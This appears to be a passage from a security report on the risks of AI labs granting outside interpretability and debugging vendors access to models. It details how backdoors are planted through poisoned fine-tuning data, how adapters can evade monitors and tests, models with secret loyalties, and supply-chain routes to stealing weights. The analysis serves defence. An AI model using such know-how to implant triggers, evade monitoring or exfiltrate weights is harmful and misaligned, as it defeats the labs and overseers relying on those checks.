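*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later examined how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish too.

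The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

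A second set of experiments is closer to what a debugging vendor does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so ordinary safety tests would not have revealed the problem.

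The attacker in these experiments could change some training examples but needed no access to the weights. A vendor that supplies corrections for fine-tuning has that much control. Souly and colleagues note that labs often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but say there is less research on how practical this is than on the poisoning of public web pages.

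These results may not fully apply to frontier models, because the models tested were far smaller and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than writing subtly flawed code. More training on clean data also slowly weakened a related backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, so a lab that keeps training a model after a vendor's work may also weaken some backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* is a reason not to rely on this, because it showed that backdoors can survive safety training.

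Poisoning has also worked outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text created a backdoor that let users bypass the model's safeguards, and Pliny needed no access to DeepSeek to plant it.

Filtering the data is only a partial defence. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe "inductive" backdoors, which a model learns by generalising from data that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

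### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne's greatest long-term concern is a model with a secret loyalty. Unlike a backdoor, which activates only when its trigger appears, a secret loyalty would lead the model to work towards an attacker's goals in many situations. Such a model could plan, adapt and hide its actions from its testers.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the same kind of data poisoning that gives a weak model a simple bias could give a more capable one the ability to scheme for the attacker. They judged in June 2026 that models could not yet scheme in this way but might be able to soon. They doubt that poisoning public web data would be precise enough. Poisoning data used late in training is more promising for an attacker because an insider can see the lab's filters and design examples to pass them. A vendor working inside the lab might be able to see them too.

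No experiment described here has produced a secret loyalty of this kind, so the threat is more speculative than that of backdoors. Such a loyalty would also be harder to test for, because it has no trigger for a lab to search for.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It proves that the company can hide some backdoors from any practical test. One proof covers customers who can only query the model, and another covers customers who can also read its weights.

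The result for customers without the weights uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can produce a valid one. The attacker treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z:

- if z is a valid signature of m, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer;
- otherwise, it gives its normal answer.

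Finding even one input that sets off the backdoor would require forging a signature. The method works for any classifier, and its proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most modern cryptography does. But the method doesn't hide the signature checker, so someone who reads the weights might notice it.

The stronger result applies to customers who have the weights and the training data, but it covers only very simple networks. One of these has a single hidden layer and computes

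h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the lists gᵢ at random and then trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. The attacker picks a secret list k and draws gᵢ that look random but make each gᵢ·k close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input reverses the sign of every term, and therefore the answer. Telling these gᵢ from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

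This does not show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable. The stronger theorem covers networks whose hidden weights stay as the attacker drew them, whereas training a language model adjusts all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They show that an attacker can rebuild any network so that this kind of training leaves it unchanged, but the change adds a layer, which a lab that knew its own architecture would notice.

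A lab that hires a tooling vendor is also in a stronger position than the customer in the theorem, because it has the original model. It can see exactly which weights the vendor changed, even if it can't tell what every change does.

Other researchers have since studied systems closer to modern ones. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) cites two backdoor constructions from 2026, one with a proof of undetectability under its own assumptions and another that resists known defences. Draguns and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, by building cryptographic functions into its weights. A lab could inspect those weights and still be unable to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

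*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on poisoned examples can't create a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossibly hard to reconstruct. A defender with as many labelled examples as the model learned the rule from can run the same training and learn it too.

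Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, compared with 85% to 93% for the defender's models. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than chance.

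A lab that doesn't suspect a backdoor has no labelled examples of triggers to learn from, and may get some only after an incident. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It might cover a vendor that only supplies training data, but a vendor with write access to the weights could use an attack outside its scope.

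### One altered adapter on its way into service

Hurel and colleagues organise their recommended controls by type of harm, but have no entry for model manipulation. Banerjee and Aarne propose measures that fill much of that gap. A hypothetical case shows where these measures would help.

For example, a vendor might train an adapter to stop a lab's coding model from inventing functions that don't exist. An intruder using a vendor employee's login could add a few hundred examples to the training data. The adapter would still fix the fault, but it would also make the model write insecure code whenever a file mentions a particular bank.

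The lab is most likely to stop this during training. If it keeps the data in tamper-resistant storage and logs every change, it can see when the extra examples appeared and whose account added them. This is easier if the training happens on the lab's machines. The lab could also repeat the training and compare the two adapters, but training runs are hard to reproduce exactly, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering.

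The vendor then sends the adapter with a signed hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The signature shows that the hash came from the vendor. Together they would reveal a file swapped in transit, but they don't detect this attack because the intruder altered the file before the vendor signed it.

Next the lab tests the model's answers. If one test prompt in a million mentions the bank, a run of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it:

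(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90.

A trigger made of random characters would almost never come up. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover backdoors.

The lab can compare the model with a trusted earlier version to see which parts the adapter changes, and reject an adapter that affects layers outside the agreed job. But in this case the fix and the backdoor share the same small grids. Banerjee and Aarne say that direct changes to weights leave clear traces, but their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. A carefully trained adapter needn't leave such traces.

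The lab can also use white-box probes, small classifiers that detect signs of particular behaviour in a model's activations. Banerjee and Aarne say that white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, though attackers can design backdoors to evade them. A probe for deliberately insecure code might find nothing until the bank's name appears, so it could be more useful for monitoring the model in use than for testing it before release.

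Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve the model before it goes into service, and someone independent to confirm that it matches the approved version. Two-person approval would stop an insider acting alone from substituting another adapter. It may not stop this adapter, because its test results are good and neither approver can tell from its weights what it does.

Once the model is running, the lab can regularly compare the hash of its weights with the hash of a read-only reference copy. If the lab has merged the adapter into the weights, it must calculate a new reference hash itself, since the merged weights W′ differ from the original weights W. Matching hashes rule out later changes to the weights, but detecting changes to the code that runs the model requires separate checks, such as attestation. The lab can also use a read-only copy of the original weights to restore the model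 if it discovers the backdoor.

In this example, every hash matches and every approval is genuine. Those checks confirm only that the lab is running the file it chose, and the file was already compromised when the lab chose it.

### What ServeGuard certifies

ServeGuard, which Dahlem and Vieira of the software company Red Hat described in September 2026, is meant to rule out one kind of hidden behaviour by restricting how the vendor builds the adapter. It starts from a monitor that reads only some of the directions in a model's activations. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a monitor on one attention head does not read 640 of the 768 directions. An adapter that responds to those 640 can act on information that the monitor does not read.

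Looking for adapters that use the ignored directions doesn't reliably identify malicious ones, because legitimate adapters use those directions too. Dahlem and Vieira found that an ordinary trained adapter for GPT-2 had 88% of its strength in those directions, and a random adapter had 91%.

ServeGuard instead requires the vendor to build the adapter from what the monitor sees. If the monitor is a grid M and the adapter is BA, the vendor must choose A so that

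A = CM

for some grid C. Any change δ that the monitor can't see has Mδ = 0, so the adapter's response to it is BAδ = BCMδ = 0. For example, if a model had only two directions and the monitor watched the first, every entry in A for the second would have to be zero.

The vendor uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that A has this form. Outsiders can check the certificate without seeing A. The company that runs the adapter receives A and checks the equation exactly before loading the file. For all of GPT-2's layers, the proof took 555 seconds to make and 4.1 seconds to check. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, adapters limited to a quarter of the directions kept 98% to 99% of the usual improvement.

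The certificate covers only an adapter's changes to the value path, the part of an attention layer that determines what information it passes on. It doesn't cover changes to the other parts of attention or the feed-forward blocks, or behaviour that depends on directions the monitor watches. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passed every check and still responded seven times as strongly to a trigger prompt as to others. The adapter that targets the bank could also pass if the monitored directions captured the bank's name.

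The guarantee also ends when the file is loaded. ServeGuard doesn't confirm that the inference server uses the adapter it checked, which matters if the same vendor supplies the server.

Dahlem and Vieira designed the system for public base models, so that anyone can calculate M. A frontier lab could calculate M for its own secret model, but it would have to give M to the vendor, who needs it to train the adapter. Because M is built from the model's attention weights, the lab would have to reveal information about those weights to get the assurance.

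### Relying on a vendor to find tampering

Interpretability vendors sell the white-box analysis that might detect a malicious adapter. A lab may therefore ask a vendor to look for tampering that the vendor's own access made possible. The same company may both monitor and debug a lab's training runs, as Goodfire is to do at OpenAI.

Even if the vendor is honest, an intruder in its systems could alter both the adapter and the feature dictionary that the lab uses to inspect the adapter. Similarly, Dahlem and Vieira say that audits under confidentiality agreements still require trust, but in the auditor.

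A lab can separate the two jobs. Its own staff, or a second vendor, could train probes on activations that they recorded with software from another source. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments do something similar by buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. For a lab, however, using a second vendor gives another company access to the model's internals and so adds a route for theft.

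The lab could also test the vendor by putting backdoors into test copies of a model and seeing whether the vendor finds them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar check for data filters, using planted harmful examples that the filters should catch. Planted backdoors would expose a weak tool, or one that an intruder had broadly disabled. But a vendor that wanted to hide only its own backdoor could pass by reporting all the planted ones.

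A false diagnosis is easier to check when it is specific. If a vendor says that a feature only makes answers wordy, the lab can turn that feature down in its own copy of the model and see whether it still refuses dangerous requests. To do this, the lab needs the feature's direction and the supporting data as well as the vendor's conclusion. If the vendor instead reports that it found no tampering, the lab has much less to test.

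## Vendor staff, credentials and access that outlasts the job

A lab that gives a vendor access to a model has to trust people it didn't hire. The vendor decides how thoroughly to vet applicants, who works on which project and how closely to supervise its staff. The lab may never hear that a vendor employee is deep in debt or about to join a competitor. It is more likely to notice such problems among its own staff, whose laptops it manages and whose work it sees every day.

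RAND lists 38 routes to stealing model weights, and it counts vendors with access to information as a separate route from attacks through a supplier's code. An attacker may find it easier to get an insider hired by a vendor than by a lab. Outsiders can also get in through a supplier, as when unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026.

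Even a small vendor can add a lot of risk. Suppose that 50 lab employees can reach a model's weights, and that each has a 0.1% chance of misusing that access in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

If a vendor adds 20 people and weaker checks raise the chance to 0.5% for each of them, the total becomes

1 − (0.999^50 × 0.995^20) ≈ 14%.

These rates are invented, but in this example the vendor's 20 people contribute more risk than the lab's 50.

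The 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that labs should put significant effort into reducing it. They disagreed widely about how feasible particular attacks are, including bribery and attacks through suppliers. Only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats.

### Who misuses a vendor's access

A malicious employee acts for personal gain or out of resentment. At a tooling vendor, such an employee already has a login and a good reason to look at the model's internals, so the early steps of a theft can look like ordinary work.

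Other employees act for somebody else. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting the attacker's own candidate hired. An employee facing extortion may have had a clean record and good intentions when the vendor hired them. In one alleged case, described in the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, US prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of looking up users' private information and passing it to Saudi officials.

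Some employees do harm through carelessness. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left an online folder public. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. Hurel and colleagues present this as an example of lingering access, because an intruder could have kept returning to the folder unnoticed, but the exposure began with carelessness.

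A lab's systems may be unable to distinguish an outsider using an employee's login from a real insider. The stolen login may also belong to a program rather than a person. Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 attack on Salesloft's chatbot Drift, which businesses connect to their customer records. The attackers stole Drift's tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without anybody logging in. They used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data, then searched it for more passwords and keys.

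### Leaks through approved recipients

The public cases most similar to a leak by a tooling vendor's employee involve researchers and customers who received copies of the weights with the developer's permission.

Meta's LLaMA weights were on BitTorrent by early March 2023, weeks after approved researchers received them. Two US senators later criticised Meta for distributing the model without restricting access. Meta had checked who could receive the weights, but had no technical control that stopped a recipient from passing them on. Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure because Meta never intended to publish the files, though whoever uploaded them probably did so deliberately.

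The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A compressed version of one of its language models appeared online under another name, and users suspected it was Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said the copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leaked file but doesn't prevent copying. Mistral had no control over what the customer's employees did with the file.

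RAND cites these two leaks as one known case, "and arguably two", in which the weights of a leading model of its time leaked and could not be recovered. Both developers had approved the organisation or researcher who received the weights. Such approval is a limited check, because a customer or vendor may then give the files to employees the developer does not know about.

### Cases involving the labs' own engineers

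Google software engineer Linwei Ding carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider, though the case involved neither a vendor nor model weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this time, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and setting up another. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

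Ding had legitimate access to Google's network, and the uploads went on for nearly a year. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google found the uploads when it searched his network history, after learning that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. So it had the necessary records, but no control that blocked the uploads or flagged them at the time. Limits on the volume of outgoing data would not have helped much, because 2,000 pages of text come to only a few megabytes.

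In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

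The other recent case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that an engineer had been near the room about six times that month with no authority to enter it, and had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, which allegedly filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

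Police arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A judge later allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which quotes the motion from CNBC. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was over.

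If the allegations are true, the engineer needed access to the building but not to the model. Vendor researchers who work inside a lab also have access to the building. RAND lists planting portable devices as one way to steal weights, and notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

### Accounts, keys and copies that survive the contract

Accounts are the simplest case of access that outlasts the job. A lab can set every vendor login to expire when the contract ends, but some vendor employees leave before then, and the lab may not know.

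For example, a vendor might have 20 people with logins that last a year. If four leave at times spread evenly over the year, each login stays open for another six months on average, so people who no longer work there have 24 months of access in total. If the logins expire every 30 days and the vendor has to request each renewal, the average falls to 15 days and the total to two months.

Keys used by programs are easier to forget, because departing staff don't hand them in. A monitoring tool may need a key to fetch activations every few minutes, and an engineer may have copied that key into a script, a settings file and a colleague's laptop. Some programs also hold refresh tokens, which they can exchange for a new access key when the old one expires. The attackers who hit Drift stole tokens of this kind. Making access keys expire after an hour gives little protection if the refresh token works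 for months.

The vendor's software can also allow access after the job ends. Hurel and colleagues rate tools connected to a model as high risk for lingering access, because a backdoor in one could still let an attacker in after the evaluation. The lab needs to remove the software as well as the accounts, which is difficult if the lab's engineers have come to rely on the software.

Cancelling a vendor's logins and keys does not delete the copies it already has. After a debugging job, a vendor may still have recorded activations, test transcripts, saved versions of the model, trained sparse autoencoders and backups of all of these. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms that require the vendor to destroy data. The lab usually has to take the vendor's word that it did, because no inspection can prove that nobody kept another copy. The lab can avoid this problem only by keeping the data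 on its own machines from the start.

Some copies also remain legitimately useful to the vendor after the job. It may want to keep a sparse autoencoder to help its next customer, or transcripts to test new versions of its product. The contract therefore needs to specify who owns what the vendor makes from the model and what happens to the model's files.

### Knowledge carried between competing labs

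A vendor's researchers also keep what they have learned. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, partly because it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Knowledge of a training method that worked, or of an expensive one that failed, can leave the same way. Ding's case suggests that such knowledge may be valuable even without a model. He had not taken one, but he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

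Knowledge can pass between a vendor's clients through its product, as well as through employees who clearly break the rules by telling one client another's secrets. Suppose a vendor finds, while working for one lab, that its monitor catches deception best when it reads activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and makes that the default setting in the next version. A competing lab that buys the update benefits from the first lab's experiment, although nobody has copied a file or mentioned the first lab.

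A researcher's general skill is hard to separate from a client's secrets. Labs hire specialist vendors partly for their experience with many models, and a vendor that had to forget each job would be much less useful. Knowing that monitors tend to work well in later layers would do little for a competitor, but knowing the exact mix of data that fixed a fault in an unreleased model could be much more useful. Goodfire, which has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, will have to make such distinctions.

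A vendor can assign separate teams to competing clients, with separate storage and chat channels, and make staff wait some months before moving between them. This limits what any one person knows about both clients. It is hard for a small company with few senior researchers, who may have to supervise both teams. Both teams probably also use and improve the same code. To separate the clients fully, the vendor would have to withhold improvements made for one client from the product it sells to the other, at least until the first client approved them.

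Hurel and colleagues recommend that labs approve access on a need-to-know basis and divide their systems into compartments. A lab could, for example, give a vendor's researchers the activations they need without telling them how it trained the model.

### What personnel controls can stop

No single measure works against every kind of misuse.

| Control | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
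| Screening | Applicants with false histories or known conflicts of interest | People who change, or come under pressure, after they pass |
| Two-person authorisation | One insider, or one stolen login, acting alone | Two people working together, or an approver who doesn't check |
| Hardware keys | Remote use of a stolen password | Misuse by the key's owner, or theft of a program's token |
| Session logging | Unusual copying, if somebody reviews it in time | Theft that looks like the agreed work |
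| Expiring credentials | Use of forgotten accounts and keys | Misuse before the expiry date, or use of copies already taken |
| Separate client teams | Direct contact with two competitors' secrets | Transfer through shared managers, code or job moves |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Disclosure by people who fear being sued | Theft by people beyond the reach of the courts |

Screening people when they are hired has limited value because their circumstances can change later. Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing three years later, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. Labs can ask vendors to repeat the checks, and can approve each person themselves, as OpenAI does for Transluce's staff. But they still depend on the vendor to report a change in someone's behaviour.

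Two-person authorisation is stronger because it doesn't require the lab to know who is dishonest. If one vendor employee in 200 would help steal a model, and the system pairs people at random, both people would be willing to help in only about one pair in 40,000. But an attacker might recruit two employees who are friends, or take over two accounts. At least one approver should work for the lab, so that an intruder in the vendor's systems can't supply both approvals.

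A researcher may send thousands of small requests in a day, so requiring approval for each one would make interpretability work impossible. Requiring approval is more practical for rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting a large recording, loading new code into the inference server or changing the weights.

A hardware key is a small device that an employee needs in order to log in. It defeats most attempts to trick people out of their passwords, because it responds only to the genuine site. But it protects only the login, so an attacker who controls the employee's computer can wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session.

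Session logs, which record what each user did, are most useful when the vendor's job is narrowly defined, because the lab then knows what normal activity looks like. For example, an export of activations from layer 50 is suspicious if the vendor's task concerns layer 20. The logs also need to be on systems that vendor staff can't alter, which is hard to arrange if the model runs on the vendor's own machines. If nobody looks at the logs until after a theft, even a complete record may help only with the investigation, as the Google case showed.

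Legal agreements are slow to enforce. Almost two years passed between Ding's indictment and the jury's verdict, and the case is still under appeal. A court can punish a thief or order a company to stop using stolen documents, but it can't retrieve weights that strangers have already downloaded.

Contracts can do more while a breach is still going on. Hurel and colleagues recommend a security assessment before outsiders receive any access, and contract terms that require them to report breaches. They make the developer responsible for every technical control, and both sides responsible for most of the procedural and contractual ones. The developer can cancel a stolen login within minutes, but if it was stolen from the vendor's systems, the developer may need the vendor to identify it first.

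## What earlier software supply-chain attacks show

An attacker who can't recruit or impersonate a vendor's employee may still get in with a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through a supplier's software, systems or credentials. Six such attacks between 2020 and 2026 each exploited something customers usually trust, such as a signed update or a well-known package name. No public account of them reports stolen model weights, but a similar attack could work against an interpretability or debugging tool that runs next to the weights.

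### A signed update to a monitoring tool

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that businesses and governments use to monitor their networks. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" so that it could monitor their systems. Those privileges also made Orion valuable to attackers.

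The SolarWinds attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, interfered with the build, the process that turns programmers' source code into the program that customers install. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the tool the attackers left on the build server. The tool checked every second whether a build had started. If it found an Orion build, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original file back. It checked the files' hashes before the swap to avoid causing a failed build, which might have led the programmers to investigate.

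The attackers did not change the code in SolarWinds' repository, so a review of it would not have revealed the attack. SolarWinds then signed the compromised update with its genuine certificate, so customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

SolarWinds says in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* that the attackers began inserting the backdoor on 20 February 2020. According to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, the company learned of it almost ten months later, on 12 December, from the security firm FireEye. Two customers had already asked for help with problems that SolarWinds now suspects were related. SolarWinds investigated one of these cases with the customer and two outside security companies, but they didn't find the backdoor.

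Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a version of SolarWinds' Orion software that contained a backdoor. SolarWinds estimates in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The backdoor needed to contact the attackers' server, so it could not harm customers who had installed Orion on a machine without internet access.

A vendor's inference server holds the model weights in memory, so it would be a more direct target than SolarWinds' Orion software. A lab could read the vendor's source code, check the signature on every update and still install a server that an attacker had altered during the build.

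### A script that customers download each time

Codecov's software measures how much of a program its developers have tested. Customers' automated build systems downloaded a Codecov script, the Bash Uploader, and ran it to send in their results. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)*, the attacker found a storage key inside a software image Codecov had published and used it to edit the script. The edited version also sent the attacker customers' environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and keys.

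The attackers first changed Codecov's script on 31 January 2021, and Codecov found out on 1 April, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021). A customer had calculated the script's hash, seen that it didn't match the one Codecov had published on GitHub, and emailed the company. Codecov had 29,000 customers, CyberScoop reported. Investigators said the attackers had got into hundreds of customers' networks, according to Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021).

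A tool that diagnoses failed training runs could be in a similar position. It might run in a job whose environment variables include the key to the lab's model storage. An attacker who altered the tool would only have to send out that key, a short piece of text, and could then try to download the weights directly from the storage service. The download would fail if the lab accepted the key only from its own machines.

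### A package with the right name

PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training AI models. In December 2022, its nightly builds, which are test versions published daily, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept in its own index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The standard installer gave PyPI precedence, so it installed the malicious package instead of PyTorch's (PyTorch, 2022).

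The malicious package was available from 25 to 30 December, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reported over 2,300 downloads. The package collected environment variables, users' login keys for other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out disguised as lookups to DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The owner of the receiving domain said he was a researcher looking for companies with this weakness, but experts quoted in TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* said an ethical hacker wouldn't have taken login keys.

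The program only uploaded files smaller than 99,999 bytes, so 1,000 files from the home folder came to at most 100 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, is 10,000 times as large. The program could therefore have stolen login credentials for a machine that held weights, but not the weights themselves.

Interpretability vendors may also keep private packages, such as ones for recording activations. If a lab's installer looked in a public index first, an outsider who learned a package's name could get code onto the machines where the lab runs the vendor's tool. PyTorch fixed the problem by renaming its package and registering a placeholder on PyPI under the new name.

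### A trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Its attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, was one of the people in charge of the project. Jia Tan had spent months contributing to it and gaining the trust of its maintainer, Lasse Collin. By the end of November 2022, the project's description named both as maintainers, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

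Collin's page about the incident, *xz backdoor* (Tukaani, 2024), confirms that Jia Tan later created and signed two releases that contained a backdoor. The signatures were genuine. Part of the backdoor was in the downloadable release files but not in the project's public code repository, so someone reviewing the repository would not have seen the complete attack.

The software developer Andres Freund found the backdoor in XZ by accident. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time on machines running Debian's development version. He at first suspected Debian's copy of XZ. On 29 March 2024, he announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that the backdoor was in XZ's own releases. Because he found it in a development version, many users still had time to avoid the affected releases.

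Interpretability tools also depend on open-source software. Goodfire, for example, built its recording system on SGLang, an inference server with many dependencies. A patient attacker could become a maintainer of one of them without applying for a job at the vendor or the lab, and so would not be subject to the vendor's background checks.

### A stolen connection between two services

In August 2025, thieves stole tokens belonging to Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, and used them to request customers' records from Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Salesloft's customers had approved Drift's connection to those records, so the requests appeared to come from Drift and the thieves didn't need to change any software. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the theft. According to Salesloft's account, which Hurel and colleagues cite, the thieves hoped to find credentials in the data,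 including keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake.

An interpretability vendor might similarly host a dashboard that fetches activations from a lab every few minutes. Someone who stole the dashboard's token could make the same requests as the vendor. If the lab had also let the dashboard steer the model, the thief could steer it too. The token wouldn't give access to the weight files unless the lab had granted that access, so the harm depends on the permissions the lab approved.

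### The security scanner and LiteLLM

Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, suffered a breach in 2026 that began with LiteLLM, a package used by AI companies. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets software send requests to many companies' AI models in the same format. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists Mercor as the first victim to officially confirm a breach.

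The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to check their software for security flaws. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used one of the project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also compromised 75 of the 76 version tags for the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label that points to a version of the code, and someone with enough access can make it point to different code.

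LiteLLM's build system ran the Trivy scanner without specifying an exact version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that the scan shared an environment with the step that published new releases. The publishing passwords were stored there permanently, and the malicious scanner could read them.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The code searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address LiteLLM doesn't own. One version also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could run even if nobody used LiteLLM.

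PyPI blocked the compromised LiteLLM packages after about 40 minutes. Outsiders had warned of the compromise, including a user whose warning appears in the forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* and a researcher, Rami McCarthy, who documented the malicious file and the address that received the data. Some affected users had LiteLLM only because another package had installed it.

Three days later, the same campaign altered a package from the communications company Telnyx (Datadog Security Labs, *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI*, 2026). In May, a separate attack put malicious code into more than 170 packages, including the one developers use to access Mistral's models, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package.

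Mercor's breach started with a supplier of its supplier. An AI lab's vendor could easily include a gateway like LiteLLM in its evaluation tool, and the vendor's build system probably runs a scanner like Trivy. A lab that reviews only the vendor's own code would miss an attack that came through such a supplier.

### Where weights differ from passwords

These attacks mostly targeted data small enough to send easily. Environment variables take up a few kilobytes, whereas a large model can take up a terabyte, so limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than they protect passwords. An attacker can get around these limits by stealing a storage key and downloading the weights by another route, as in the example of the tool that diagnoses training runs. A lab therefore needs to limit outgoing data from the storage system as well as from the machine that runs the vendor's tool.

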